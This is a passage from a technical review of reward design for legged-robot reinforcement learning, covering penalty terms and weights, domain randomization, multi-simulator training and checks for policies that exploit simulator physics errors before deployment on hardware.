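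Qian and colleagues also square the change here. Their penalty for a movement split over two steps is half the penalty for the same movement in one step, so it favours gradual commands. The unsquared penalty is the same in both cases, so it only discourages movement. They also warn that a robot can fail on hardware if its motion frequency is too low or too high, which suggests that this weight has an upper limit. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz gave smoothness more weight than comparable rewards do and saw better performance at high speeds, but they give no figures for the improvement.

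#### Joint acceleration and torque

With the Go1 weights, the penalty per time step is 0.1 for a joint accelerating at 500 rad/s² and 0.01 for one producing a torque of 20 newton-metres. A 1% improvement in speed tracking would add 0.05 to the reward, five times that torque penalty.

A larger torque penalty could favor some exploits. Suppose the contact solver adds energy when it pushes feet that overlap the floor back out. A policy that uses this energy to hop needs less torque than one that hops using only its motors, so it loses less reward to the penalty. An acceleration penalty works better in this case because a sudden push from the floor also accelerates the joints.

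Bronars and colleagues penalize joint speed and torque only above one sixth of the hardware limits, and only after the policy has learned the task, so the penalty doesn't interfere with early learning or gentle movements.

#### Foot clearance and air time

The clearance penalty of Qian and colleagues depends on both the height h of each foot and its horizontal speed:

r = −k Σ (hᵢ − h_target)²‖vᵢ‖²

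The clearance term penalizes a foot for moving at the wrong height, so it penalizes a dragged foot but not a planted one. Unlike the slip penalty, it doesn't depend on whether the simulator has registered a contact. With a target of 8 cm, a foot gliding 4 mm above the floor receives 90% of the penalty for one dragging along it, while a slip penalty can miss the gliding foot completely.

The air-time term discourages quick taps. If the program applies it when a foot lands, a step of 0.1 seconds receives a reward of -0.375 and a step of 0.3 seconds receives 0.625. The formula has no upper limit, so the reward keeps increasing for longer steps. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also penalize differences in air time between the feet, which would discourage holding one leg in the air. Designers commonly add reward terms like this to limit the side effects of other terms.

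### What happens when terms are removed

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz tested their finished policy on the robot without removing its penalties one at a time. Flores Alvarez, Zargarbashi and colleagues did remove individual terms in *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025). Their robot, Cosmo, is a 25 kg humanoid built to look like a film character, with a 4 kg head and decorative shells that a hard landing could break. Part of its reward measures how closely its movements resemble recorded walking, and a group of safety terms covers foot height and angle and the contact force in a stumble.

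Without either the foot-height term or the stumble term, the robot took faster steps and its contact forces spiked. With all the terms, a step lasted about 12 control steps, or 0.24 seconds, and the force was lower and more spread out. The comparison apparently comes from simulation and covers a short stretch of walking. This is good evidence that the terms change how the simulated robot lands, but it doesn't show how the policies without them would have behaved on hardware.

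Flores Alvarez and colleagues also varied the weights on whole groups of terms and trained each setting with five random seeds. All scores are from simulation, and higher is better.

| Weights on smooth motion, task and safety | Task score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.758 | 0.566 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.757 | 0.567 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.4 | 0.743 | 0.693 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.739 | 0.699 |

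For this robot and this range of weights, increasing the safety weight had little effect on task performance. Doubling it raised the safety score by about 0.13 and lowered the task score by about 0.02. Scores within each setting varied by about 0.1, so the drop in task score could be chance, and the gain in safety is only slightly larger than the variation.

The foot terms were not enough by themselves. The recorded motions included Cosmo walking under a conventional controller. When the researchers left out the walking recordings, the robot took rapid, ineffective steps and barely lifted its feet, even though the reward still included the foot-height term. They concluded that good foot movements required an example to imitate as well as a reward.

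### What penalties cost

A penalty that is too heavy can make standing still the best policy. With the Go1's speed-tracking term, which has a weight of 5, a robot that stands still when told to walk at speed v still earns 5e^(−v). Walking perfectly therefore gains

5(1 − e^(−v))

Before penalties, walking earns 3.2 more reward per time step than standing still when the commanded speed is 1 m/s, but only 0.9 more at 0.2 m/s. Suppose that walking incurs 1.5 more in penalties than standing at either speed. With only these terms, training would favour walking at 1 m/s and standing still at 0.2 m/s. An engineer who tested only fast commands would miss the problem. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz include rewards for stepping, with a weight of 10 on the gait pattern alone, which make standing still much less attractive.

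The timing of a penalty matters as well as its size. A policy that can't walk yet receives penalties for its clumsy movements and little reward for speed, so it may learn to stop moving before it learns to walk. Seo and colleagues start with small penalties and increase them as the robot stays upright for longer. They say this makes it considerably easier for the policy to explore different movements. The final weights can then be fairly large, but the schedule adds more settings to choose.

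A policy can also learn to get around a penalty. The overlap check in *IndustReal* samples 1,000 points. If they all lay on the surface of a peg 16 mm wide and 50 mm long, they would be about 1.7 mm apart, and a sharp corner of the socket could fit between them. *IndustReal* also describes the check as running "each episode" and using one pair of positions for the plug and socket. If this description is literal, the check would miss an overlap at any other moment. *AutoMate* avoids this problem by checking at every time step.

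In the two-gait example, a policy could avoid the slip penalty by sliding where the simulator did not detect contact. Combining penalties that rely on different measurements, such as slip and clearance, makes this harder.

Every new term also needs a weight. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, cite a locomotion reward with 16 terms and 11 distinct hand-picked values, and estimate that adjusting one setting can take four more training runs. By that estimate, one pass through the 19 weights of the Go1 reward would take 76 runs, or nine and a half days on one graphics card at three hours per run. The recipe of Seo and colleagues has nine weights and 15-minute runs, so one pass would take nine hours. Most of this difference comes from faster training, since nine weights with three-hour runs would still take four and a half days.

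Some terms need new settings for every task. According to *ConCent* (2026), an engineer who designs an insertion reward by hand must specify the position of the hole, the height of a fully seated part, the size and scale of each term, and the threshold for success.

### Limits in place of weights

In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer specifies a limit, such as a maximum tilt, and the algorithm adjusts the penalties to keep the robot within it. A limit is easier to choose than a weight because it has physical units and can come from a data sheet. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong reduce the weight on the task reward as penalties approach their limits. With a single limit, the task reward keeps 75% of its weight when the robot is at half the limit and none when it reaches the limit. In simulation, their 60 kg quadruped almost never tilted beyond its limit of 0.2 radians during training.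 They cite tests in which earlier constrained methods broke their limits about 300 to 1,300 times per 1,000 episodes. However, a fixed penalty also worked well once they had searched for a good weight, with three violations in 25,000 time steps. The main difficulty with exploits remains under either method, because the simulator still supplies the measurements. For example, a floating foot with no registered contact would satisfy even a slip limit of zero.

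### Few terms or many?

Seo and colleagues argue for short rewards because long ones often make training brittle, and they add a term only when it proves necessary. Their walking reward has terms for following the commanded speed and turning rate, staying upright and controlling foot height. It penalizes odd postures, crossed or twisted feet, a tilted torso and abrupt commands, but not foot slip, contact force, joint acceleration or torque. The policies ran on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, so a robot can evidently walk without most of the penalties in the Go1 table.

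These robots received more guidance than the number of reward terms suggests. Training ended an episode whenever the torso or any other part except the feet touched the ground, which serves the same purpose as the Go1's penalties on thigh and calf contact. Training also used the joint limits to bound the motor commands, whereas the Go1 reward has a penalty of −100. It encouraged symmetrical walking, varied the physics and pushed the robots. Each of these choices can suppress some bad behaviour without being part of the reward.

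The argument for more reward terms rests on particular failures, such as the scraped calves that led Dowdy and Chagas Vaz to add contact penalties. Flores Alvarez and colleagues consider specialized terms essential for protecting Cosmo's hardware, and their force measurements support this at least in simulation. But none of these three teams compared a short reward with a long one on the same physical robot, so the successful robots show that either approach can work but not which is more reliable.

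In practice, both sides add terms in response to problems they have seen. This approach works least well against exploits, because an exploit looks like good performance in simulation, and developers may not learn that they need another term until the real robot fails. Starting with only a few terms is reasonable for a sturdy robot, since a fall does little damage and there are fewer weights to reconsider afterwards. For a robot like Cosmo, the damage from a single hard landing could outweigh the time spent tuning an extra force penalty beforehand.

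## How does randomizing the physics change which weights work?

Domain randomization can remove an exploit without any change to the reward weights, because it changes the worlds in which the policy earns its reward. Instead of maximizing the return in one simulated world, training maximizes the average return over a distribution p of physical parameters ξ, such as friction and mass:

max over θ of E_{ξ∼p}[J_w(θ, ξ)]

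J and θ have the same meaning as in the analysis by Muratore and colleagues, and the subscript w shows that the return depends on the reward weights. If the reward is a weighted sum, the average splits into one part per reward term:

E[J_w(θ, ξ)] = Σ wᵢ E[Rᵢ(θ, ξ)]

where Rᵢ is the discounted total of term i over an episode. Each weight multiplies an average over the simulated worlds, so widening a range can alter a term's influence as much as changing its weight.

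In the two-gait example, training chose the dragging gait whenever the slip weight was below 0.2. Suppose half of the simulated robots walk on a low-friction floor and half on a high-friction one. The dragging gait tracks at 0.97 on low friction but 0.45 on high friction, an average of 0.71. The ordinary gait, which lifts the feet, still tracks at 0.90 on both floors, so training chooses it even with no slip penalty.

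The result depends on how often training samples the floor that suits dragging. The following thresholds apply if each gait slips the same amount on both floors.

| Share of low-friction floors | Average tracking, dragging gait | Slip weights at which dragging wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 | Below 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.94 | Below 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.92 | Below 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.71 | None |

*Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) criticizes domain randomization for pursuing average performance, which sacrifices accuracy for robustness. Optimizing for the average can also sacrifice robustness. When 95% of floors have low friction and the slip weight is 0.1, training still picks a gait that does badly on the other 5%.

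A policy with memory could recover part of the exploit. The Go1 policies that Ma and colleagues trained take past observations and actions as input, and a network might infer from them how slippery the floor is. The robot could then drag its feet on low-friction floors and lift them on high-friction ones, for an average of 0.935. The old threshold of 0.2 would apply again on the low-friction floors, and the robot's behaviour on a real floor would depend on which simulated floor the real one resembled.

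### Errors that every simulated world shares

Random friction doesn't help if dragging is advantageous at every friction value. For example, a sliding foot floats under the convex relaxation in every simulated world, though its height varies with friction. If this lets the dragging gait track at 0.97 in all of them, its average is also 0.97, and the threshold stays at 0.2.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, express this limit mathematically. They write the simulated robot's motion as

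M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact(s) = τ_input + τ_DR(s; ξ)

The left side contains inertia, velocity-dependent forces, gravity and contact, all at the simulator's defaults. On the right, τ_input is the torque from the motors, and τ_DR is the combined effect of changing the parameters from their defaults to ξ. Randomizing the physics is therefore equivalent to adding a torque that depends on the robot's state s. The simulator's equations fix the form of that torque, and the chosen parameter ranges only determine which versions of it can occur.

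Those versions leave out some real effects, such as gear resistance that depends on recent motion and motor torque that varies with the rotor's angle. Simulators often don't allow changes to contact softness during training, so randomization can't cover errors in it either. A policy can tolerate some errors it never encountered in training, as the Go1's did on the soft yoga ball, so Cha and colleagues are too strict when they conclude that transfer requires the real discrepancy to be among the versions that randomization can produce.

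An older experiment with the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, provides hardware evidence that randomness can't make up for a large error present in every simulation. For *Sim-to-Real* (2018), researchers first trained trotting policies in a simulator with no delays and an unrealistic motor model. Even with random pushes of 130 to 220 newtons during training, the policies did well in simulation but poorly on the robot. When the researchers kept the pushes but added measured delays and a better motor model, the policies did about as well on the robot as in simulation.

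For each version, they trained 100 controllers and picked the three with the highest simulated returns to test on the robot. Choosing by simulated return may have favoured controllers that relied on the ideal motors.

### Ranges that depend on the reward

Engineers usually choose randomization ranges separately from the reward. Ma and colleagues argue that the two should be linked, because a range can include physics settings under which no policy could earn much of a given reward. Their method, the reward-aware physics prior, uses a trained policy to find which settings are reasonable.

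The process starts with a policy trained at the simulator's default physics, using the reward that GPT-4 wrote under the safety instruction. A program then varies one physical parameter at a time, such as friction, trying values of very different sizes while leaving the others at their defaults. It runs the policy at each value without retraining and records whether the policy still meets a success criterion. The lowest and highest successful values become the limits for that parameter.

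GPT-4 receives these limits, selects which parameters to randomize and sets a range for each within its limits. Ma and colleagues ran this step 16 times and trained new policies on each set of ranges, using the original reward. The table gives some of the limits for the Go1 and one of GPT-4's sets of ranges.

| Parameter | Values searched | Limits from the initial policy | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
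| Friction coefficient | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Motor strength (multiple of normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Horizontal push (m/s) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The prior did not narrow the friction range. A lower limit of zero is odd, because no robot can push itself forward on a frictionless floor. Perhaps the zero applied only to the feet and the physics engine averaged it with the floor's friction, or the success criterion was lenient. The method also changes one parameter at a time, so a policy that works with 5 kg of extra mass and works with half-strength motors might not work with both at once.

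A more serious problem arises if the initial policy is already an exploit. If the dragging gait in the two-gait example succeeds only on low friction, the prior will be a low-friction range. Retraining within that range keeps the average at 0.97 and preserves the exploit. The prior therefore depends on a sound initial reward, which the safety instruction is meant to provide. An unexpectedly narrow range could be a warning, but an artifact that helps at every friction value would produce a wide range and look robust.

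### One reward, seven choices of physics

Ma and colleagues tested the ranges on the real Go1 on the same 5-metre track. They used the same reward in every test, so the differences below come from the physics settings and chance.

| Physics during training | Speed on the robot (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ranges within the prior, average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| The full ranges of the prior | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
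| Ranges people had designed for an earlier Go1 controller | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| No randomization | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| Random ranges within the prior | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4's ranges without the prior | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4's ranges, given only the values searched | 0.08 ± 0.33 | 0.28 |

The same reward produced a good runner or a dangerous one depending on the randomization ranges. Some of the differences in average speed, such as 1.66 versus 1.43 m/s, are small compared with the variation between trials. The two lowest averages are slightly misleading because they count the 15 dangerous policies in each experiment as zero, so an average of 0.09 m/s means the one remaining policy ran at about 1.4 m/s. Without the prior, GPT-4 rarely found workable ranges.

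Policies trained on the full ranges also applied higher torques at the robot's hips than policies trained on GPT-4's narrower ranges. Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to friction, which varied from 0 to 10 and forced the robot to over-exert itself. The other ranges were wider too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of friction.

The researchers had to test all 16 sets on hardware because they couldn't rank them fairly in simulation. Each policy had trained in its own collection of worlds, so it could score well just because those worlds were easy. Weight tuning has the same problem. An engineer who changes the weights and the ranges together can't tell from the training scores which change helped, unless the old and new policies also run in the same test worlds.

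### Why new ranges can call for new weights

Widening the ranges changes how often the robot incurs each penalty. For example, even a robot that walks as well as possible slips more on icy floors and issues more abrupt commands when recovering from pushes. By the earlier calculation for the Go1's speed-tracking term, walking at 0.5 m/s earns about 2.0 more per time step than standing still, before penalties. If walking incurs 1.5 more in penalties than standing still, it remains the better choice. If harder worlds raise that difference to 2.2, standing still becomes better with the same weights. Reducing all the penalty weights by about a third would bring the difference back to about 1.5.

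Randomization can change the effect of a fixed threshold in the same way. The reward that Cha and colleagues designed for TOCABI, a humanoid of about 100 kg, penalizes a landing only if the force on the foot exceeds 1,100 newtons. At its normal mass, the robot exerts about 980 newtons when standing on one foot. Their domain-randomization baseline scaled the mass of each part by a factor from 0.6 to 1.4. A simulated copy with every part at the upper limit weighs about 1,370 newtons, so even a gentle landing on one foot could incur the penalty. In the heaviest copies, this term discourages stepping itself as well as hard landings.

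Cha and colleagues also compared narrow, medium and wide randomization ranges for TOCABI. They trained the policies in Isaac Gym and tested them in MuJoCo at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ranges and 0.27 with wide ones. They explain that very wide ranges make the policy conservative, which worsens its performance under normal conditions. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for legged robots, with failures after training on small ranges and overly cautious policies after training on large ones.

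Wide randomization ranges can also make a policy too forceful. A policy that can't tell how heavy its load is may always use enough torque for the heaviest one. The reward in the Go1 experiments had no torque term, so it didn't directly penalize over-exertion. Leaving it out did little harm at the default physics, but the hip torques suggest that the omission mattered more when friction varied from 0 to 10. Adding a torque penalty might correct this, though a weight large enough to prevent over-exertion on a normal floor could make walking impossible in the hardest simulated worlds.

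New randomization ranges don't always require new weights. Ma and colleagues added randomization without changing the reward, and the robot's average speed rose from 1.21 to 1.66 m/s. The Minitaur's reward had only two terms, distance covered and energy used, and its designers used the same energy weight in every experiment because a wide range of values worked. A reward with 19 terms can go out of balance in more ways. Comparing each term's logged average before and after changing the ranges would show which weights to reconsider.

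### Transfer without randomization

Some policies transfer well without randomized physics. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained the Laikago, another four-legged robot from Unitree, in Isaac Gym with fixed physical parameters. The policies trotted and paced (swinging both legs on one side together) on the real robot without further training. The trotting robot stayed up with 10 kg of bricks on its back and with 16 ms of added delay, close to its limits in simulation. Pacing transferred less well, and its maximum load fell from 20 kg in simulation to 8 kg on the real robot.

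Randomization also did not fix policies with other design problems. Policies that received no estimate of the body's velocity often fell sideways when pacing, whether or not they had trained with random mass, inertia, motor stiffness and delay. Policies with motors set four times as stiff also failed with or without randomization. The stiff legs followed their planned positions too closely and sometimes kicked backwards before the foot reached the ground.

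With the settings that worked, adding randomization reduced the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. Only random delay clearly helped. A policy trained without it failed when the delay exceeded 17 ms, while one trained with delays of up to 20 ms still worked at 32 ms. The real robot's delay was under 4 ms, so it didn't need this protection. Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only parameters that simulation tests have identified as a problem.

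These results seem to contradict those from the Go1, where randomization added 0.45 m/s. But the two studies agree that a policy can transfer without randomization, since the Go1's policy trained without it still covered 4.17 of the 5 metres. They also agree that badly chosen randomization is worse than none, since random ranges within the prior slowed the Go1 to 0.98 m/s.

Randomization may have affected the two robots' speeds in opposite ways because only one of them had speed to regain. Without randomization, the Go1 was about 0.5 m/s slower on hardware than in simulation. The Laikago trotted at the same top speed in both, so randomization could only make its policy more cautious. Xie and colleagues expected larger gaps between simulation and hardware for running and jumping than for the gaits they tested.

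The rewards also differed in a way that affects exploits. The Go1's reward specified a speed and a posture but no foot movement, while the Laikago earned reward for following a simple reference gait that lifts the feet high off the ground. If the Laikago had dragged its feet by keeping both swinging knees at their standing angle, each knee would have been 0.7 radians from its target halfway through the swing, and the joint-tracking term would have fallen to exp(−2 × 2 × 0.7²), or 14% of its maximum. A reference gait can therefore rule out dragging at any friction value, so preventing it depends less on randomization.

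Neither study can show which parameter mattered most for the Go1. Xie and colleagues didn't randomize floor friction or report tests of it, because they hadn't found it a significant problem. The Go1 experiments randomized friction together with a dozen other parameters.

More recent work supports the view that randomized dynamics are optional. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, measured how their robots' motors and bodies behaved, put the results into the simulator, and trained policies on a reward with only four terms. The policies transferred reliably to three main robots without randomized dynamics, and the team deployed the method on ten more. One of the four terms models the energy the motors lose, which helped cut ANYmal's energy use per unit of weight and distance by 32%.

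### Perturbing the torques

Newer methods try to vary the simulation in ways that ordinary physics parameters can't. Cha and colleagues replace the torque τ_DR with the output of a small neural network. Based on the robot's state, including which feet are touching the ground, the network outputs an extra torque of up to 50 newton-metres for each joint and a force of up to 80 newtons on the body. The program never trains this network but randomizes its connection weights at the start of each episode, so the policy faces a different unknown disturbance each time. Half of the simulated robots receive no disturbance, which helps the policy learn a proper gait.

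They compared this method with ordinary domain randomization and with random force injection, in which the added torques don't depend on the robot's state. In MuJoCo, they added springs to TOCABI's joints that had not been there in training and commanded a speed of 0.8 m/s. Policies trained with domain randomization averaged 0.00 m/s, those trained with random forces 0.06 m/s, and those trained with the neural networks 0.36 m/s. On soft, rough ground with altered feet, all three domain-randomization policies fell within 6 seconds, but all three neural-network policies kept walking for the full minute.

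All the methods worked about equally well when the real robot walked on the laboratory floor. The team then fitted different feet, added batteries and had TOCABI walk on a 6 cm gym mat. Every policy trained with domain randomization fell, the random-force policies had mixed results, and every neural-network policy crossed the mat. Each method had only a few policies, but the results consistently favored the neural-network method.

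The experiments measured robustness and didn't look for exploits. In principle, a disturbance that depends on foot contact could oppose sliding in some episodes, which would make dragging a foot less reliable. But a foot that carries half of TOCABI's weight on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 can meet about 290 newtons of drag, while the disturbance force on the body never exceeds 80 newtons. The method can therefore imitate a moderate error in friction, but not the difference between simulated feet that slide freely and real ones that stick. It also leaves the contact solver unchanged, so a slip penalty that doesn't apply to a floating foot still won't.

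### Training in several physics engines

Changing the contact solver itself requires another simulator. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained single policies in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time. Each simulator ran its own copies of a Unitree G1 humanoid, and one learning program combined the experience from all three. The robot had to imitate 14 recorded motions, and an attempt failed if the average position error of its body parts ever exceeded half a metre. The final test was in MuJoCo, which was not used in training, and no parameters were randomized.

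| Simulators used in training | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | 3.6% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | 50.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

The 52.8% improvement in the paper's abstract is a percentage-point gain over Isaac Sim, the weakest single simulator. The gain over Isaac Gym alone is 6.4 points. Isaac Sim and Genesis together did slightly worse than Genesis alone, so adding a simulator doesn't guarantee an improvement. Training also slowed from 2.1 seconds per update in Isaac Gym to 5.0 seconds with all three simulators.

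A direct comparison with parameter randomization covers only one motion. Policies trained with randomized parameters in either Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo attempts, as did a policy trained in both simulators without randomization. Adding Genesis as a third simulator raised the rate to 100%. A comparison on one motion can't show how often such a large improvement would recur.

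Lei and colleagues also present a proof that the best possible mixture of simulators has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any one of them, assuming that some mixture is closer to reality than the best single simulator. In practice, that assumption may not hold, and the mixture used may not be the best one. For example, if every engine lets feet slide too easily, no mixture of them will reproduce the grip of a real floor.

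In the two-gait example, though, a small share of better physics would be enough to favor the ordinary gait. Suppose the dragging gait tracks at 0.97 in engines with the artifact and at 0.10, as on the real floor, in engines without it. Its average falls below the ordinary gait's 0.90 once about 8% of the simulated robots run without the artifact. Using several engines can also make penalties more reliable, because one engine may register slip that another does not. However, the engines must differ in the relevant error, so combining Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim may not help, since both use PhysX.

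Lei and colleagues combined several physics engines with randomized parameters, and all the policies they deployed on a real G1 robot worked without further training. They didn't test a policy from a single engine on the robot, so it is unknown how much the extra engines contributed.

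## How can an exploit be detected before the robot is damaged?

Policies can succeed in simulation even when the physics is implausible, as *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) found for simulated objects with moving parts. Engineers therefore need checks other than the score to find exploits. The checks that take the fewest resources use only the training simulator, and those that take the most use the robot.

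### Logging quantities outside the reward

An engineer can start by running the finished policy in its own simulator and recording quantities that the reward doesn't use.

| Quantity | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest overlap at any physics step | Feet or fingers that sink into solid objects | Floating feet, creep |
| Distance a foot slides while less than 1 cm above the floor | Dragging, creep, floating slides | Wrong friction under a foot that doesn't slide |
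| Peak foot force divided by body weight | Hard landings | Landings that the simulator makes too soft |
| Main frequencies in the motor commands | Chatter that needs ideal motors | Slow movements that need ideal motors |
| Energy gained without motor work | Pushes from the contact solver | Friction that removes too little energy |

The last quantity is the change in the robot's kinetic and potential energy E, minus the work done by its motors:

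E_unexplained = ΔE − ∫ τ · q̇ dt

Here τ is the vector of joint torques and q̇ is the vector of joint speeds. On a fixed floor, with random pushes switched off, real friction and impacts only remove energy, so the result should never be clearly positive. If the solver pushes a 15 kg robot out of the floor at 0.8 m/s, as in the earlier example, the robot gains 4.8 joules. The engineer should calculate the result over short intervals, because ordinary losses during the rest of a stride could hide the gain.

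The log also has to cover every physics step. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited simulated robot arms controlled by large pretrained models. In one episode, an arm placed a can in a basket, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s within a single 4 ms step. The can gained 2.4 joules while no part of the robot was touching it. Such physics artifacts mostly made sound policies fail, so they weren't exploits, but they sometimes helped a policy succeed. One model had 19 successes that contained an artifact, and 10 of them became failures when Zhou and colleagues replayed the same motor commands with the artifact suppressed.

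The overlap that a simulator logs can be wrong. For the cans, the simulator typically reported an overlap of about 21 mm between shapes that were really 15 mm apart. A separate geometric calculation, like the sample points in *IndustReal*, avoids relying on that report. A person also needs to review automatic flags. The audit's detector was right in 37 of 40 clips from the can task, but on two other benchmarks only 26% and 30% of the flags that people checked were real artifacts. For a walking robot, a policy that already works on hardware gives a useful baseline for all five quantities.

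### Changing the time step and the solver

The engineer can then halve the simulator's time step and rerun the same policy, keeping the rate of motor commands unchanged. If the simulator used 5 ms steps and the policy acted on every fourth one, it would now use 2.5 ms steps and the policy would act on every eighth. The task score over a few hundred episodes should stay about the same.

If halving the simulator's time step clearly weakens or strengthens a behavior, the behavior may be exploiting a physics error. Under the convex relaxation, a sliding foot that floated 4 mm above the floor floats at 2 mm after the step is halved, so an exploit that depends on the gap should weaken. But if a solver removes a 4 mm overlap in one step, halving the step doubles the exit speed from 0.8 to 1.6 m/s, and an exploit that uses that speed may get stronger. The test misses errors that don't depend on the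 time step, such as creep in soft contacts, wrong collision shapes and motors modeled as ideal.

Some measurements change with the time step even without an exploit. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo with a program that adjusted penalty weights during training to make the motion smoother. When they retrained it with a coarser step of 1/60 of a second, joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold, apparently because the finer steps had been averaging out brief contact spikes. An acceleration penalty tuned at one time step can therefore be far too strong or too weak at another. Very coarse steps can also harm training. *GS-Playground* (2026) reports that training the Go1 in Isaac Lab with one physics step per command was fast but never reached a competitive reward.

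Raising the number of solver iterations tests whether the policy relies on forces that the solver hadn't finished computing. It doesn't help when the solver's inputs are wrong. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 overlapping positions in the basket and let the PhysX-based simulator separate them. With the standard settings, the can flew out in 91% of cases, typically at 8.8 m/s. With more iterations, it flew out in 90% of cases, typically at 16.8 m/s, presumably because the solver removed the overlap more completely. Limiting the separation speed to 0.1 m/s stopped the ejections.

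The false overlaps occurred because collision detection in PhysX 5.3.1 ignored triangles below a fixed size, even ones with two 1.8 cm sides. With the smaller threshold from a later version, one model's successes on five container tasks rose from 89 to 98 out of 100.

A changed score doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting a physics error. Zhou and colleagues also tried limiting the separation speed to 1 m/s throughout each episode. On one task with few artifacts, success fell from 90% to 50% because the limit altered the task.

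### Running the policy in a second simulator

A sim-to-sim test changes the contact solver, the joint model and the numerical method at once. This makes it more sensitive than changing one setting, but harder to interpret.

*Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, an undated report, moved a walking policy for the quadruped ANYmal C from the Isaac Lab simulator to MuJoCo. The robot walked stably in both simulators. Over 25 seconds, its position typically differed between them by about 0.4 to 0.5 metres in each horizontal direction, and its joint angles differed by 0.07 to 0.40 radians, depending on the joint. Peak force on the right front foot was about 400 newtons in Isaac Lab and 275 in MuJoCo.

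This success required raising the joint stiffness from 40 to 100 and smoothing the commands, so that each was 20% new command and 80% previous output. This filter removes 89% of a command that reverses at every step. The policy may have relied on rapid commands that only Isaac Lab tolerated, or the motor models may have been incompatible. Either way, an engineer should report such changes with the result, because the unmodified policy failed the test.

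*A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (Liu, 2025) compared both simulators with a real Unitree B1 quadruped that had an arm on its back. The table shows the average error in turning rate, in radians per second.

| Arm position | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.231 | 0.123 | Stable, but slower and less fluid |
| Middle | 0.118 | 0.118 | Smoothest |
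| High | 0.114 | 0.122 | Body shook |

With the arm low, the robot kept oscillating in Isaac Gym but not in MuJoCo or on hardware, so the MuJoCo test correctly indicated that the oscillation was an artifact. But neither simulator's error predicted the shaking with the arm high.

MuJoCo also had an artifact, in which the feet slid while the robot was standing still. When Liu raised the contacts' resistance to sideways motion to a hundred times the default, the sliding almost vanished and the error at rest fell to zero, which Liu calls "artefactually low error". An engineer who chose the second simulator's settings by how well the policy performed could therefore remove a useful warning.

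A failed test may also come from a mismatched robot model. *SKooP* (2026) notes that Isaac Gym sets the motors' rotor inertia to zero by default, and that this value causes failure in MuJoCo. With a small positive value, the policy stayed upright but followed turning commands less accurately. Test length and variety also matter. *Beyond Domain Randomization* ran its MuJoCo tests for 1,000 seconds with changing speed commands, and recorded torque, power and joint acceleration as well as failures.

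*PhySA* is more directly about reward weights. In one long MuJoCo run, its weight adjustments reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method, but when Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds, the reduction was 7.2% and not statistically significant. In Isaac Lab the reduction was 2.2%, within the noise, and it stayed near 1% after they rescaled the smoothness term by a factor of 50 to 60. There may therefore have been little benefit even in MuJoCo, although the 59.5% and 2.2% results alone look like a benefit that existed in only one simulator.

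#### Why two simulators can agree and both be wrong

Testing a policy in a second simulator can miss an exploit if both simulators share the same error. They may use the same physics engine, as Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim do. Even with different engines, engineers usually give both simulators the same masses, simplified collision shapes and ideal motors. If neither models the battery's voltage drop or the bending of the robot's links, a policy that relies on full power or perfectly rigid legs can pass in both.

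Agreement between simulators can also depend on their default settings. When Zhou and colleagues pushed the can 20 mm into the basket floor, it left at 1.05 m/s in MuJoCo and 1.02 m/s in Bullet, but at 10.22 m/s in Bullet with a stronger overlap correction.

A second simulator is more informative if engineers have checked it against the robot. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, describe this arrangement for Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. They first train a policy in a simplified Isaac Lab model, then train another to reproduce its movements in a MuJoCo model validated on hardware. Because they train a second policy, this isn't strictly a sim-to-sim test. They also warn that parameters measured for one simulator may not suit another, so copying them across doesn't validate the second simulator.

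### Do simulated rankings hold on a real robot?

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) provides the best measurement of whether simulated rankings predict real ones. It tested nine indoor navigation policies, covering three kinds of camera input with three training set-ups each, in the Habitat simulator and on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. Each policy had to reach a given point by moving forward in 25 cm steps or turning by 30°, and stop within 20 cm of it.

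The researchers scanned a room measuring 6.5 by 10 metres, with cardboard obstacles in three layouts, and ran the same routes in the scan and in the room. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, while a simulated evaluation took less than a minute.

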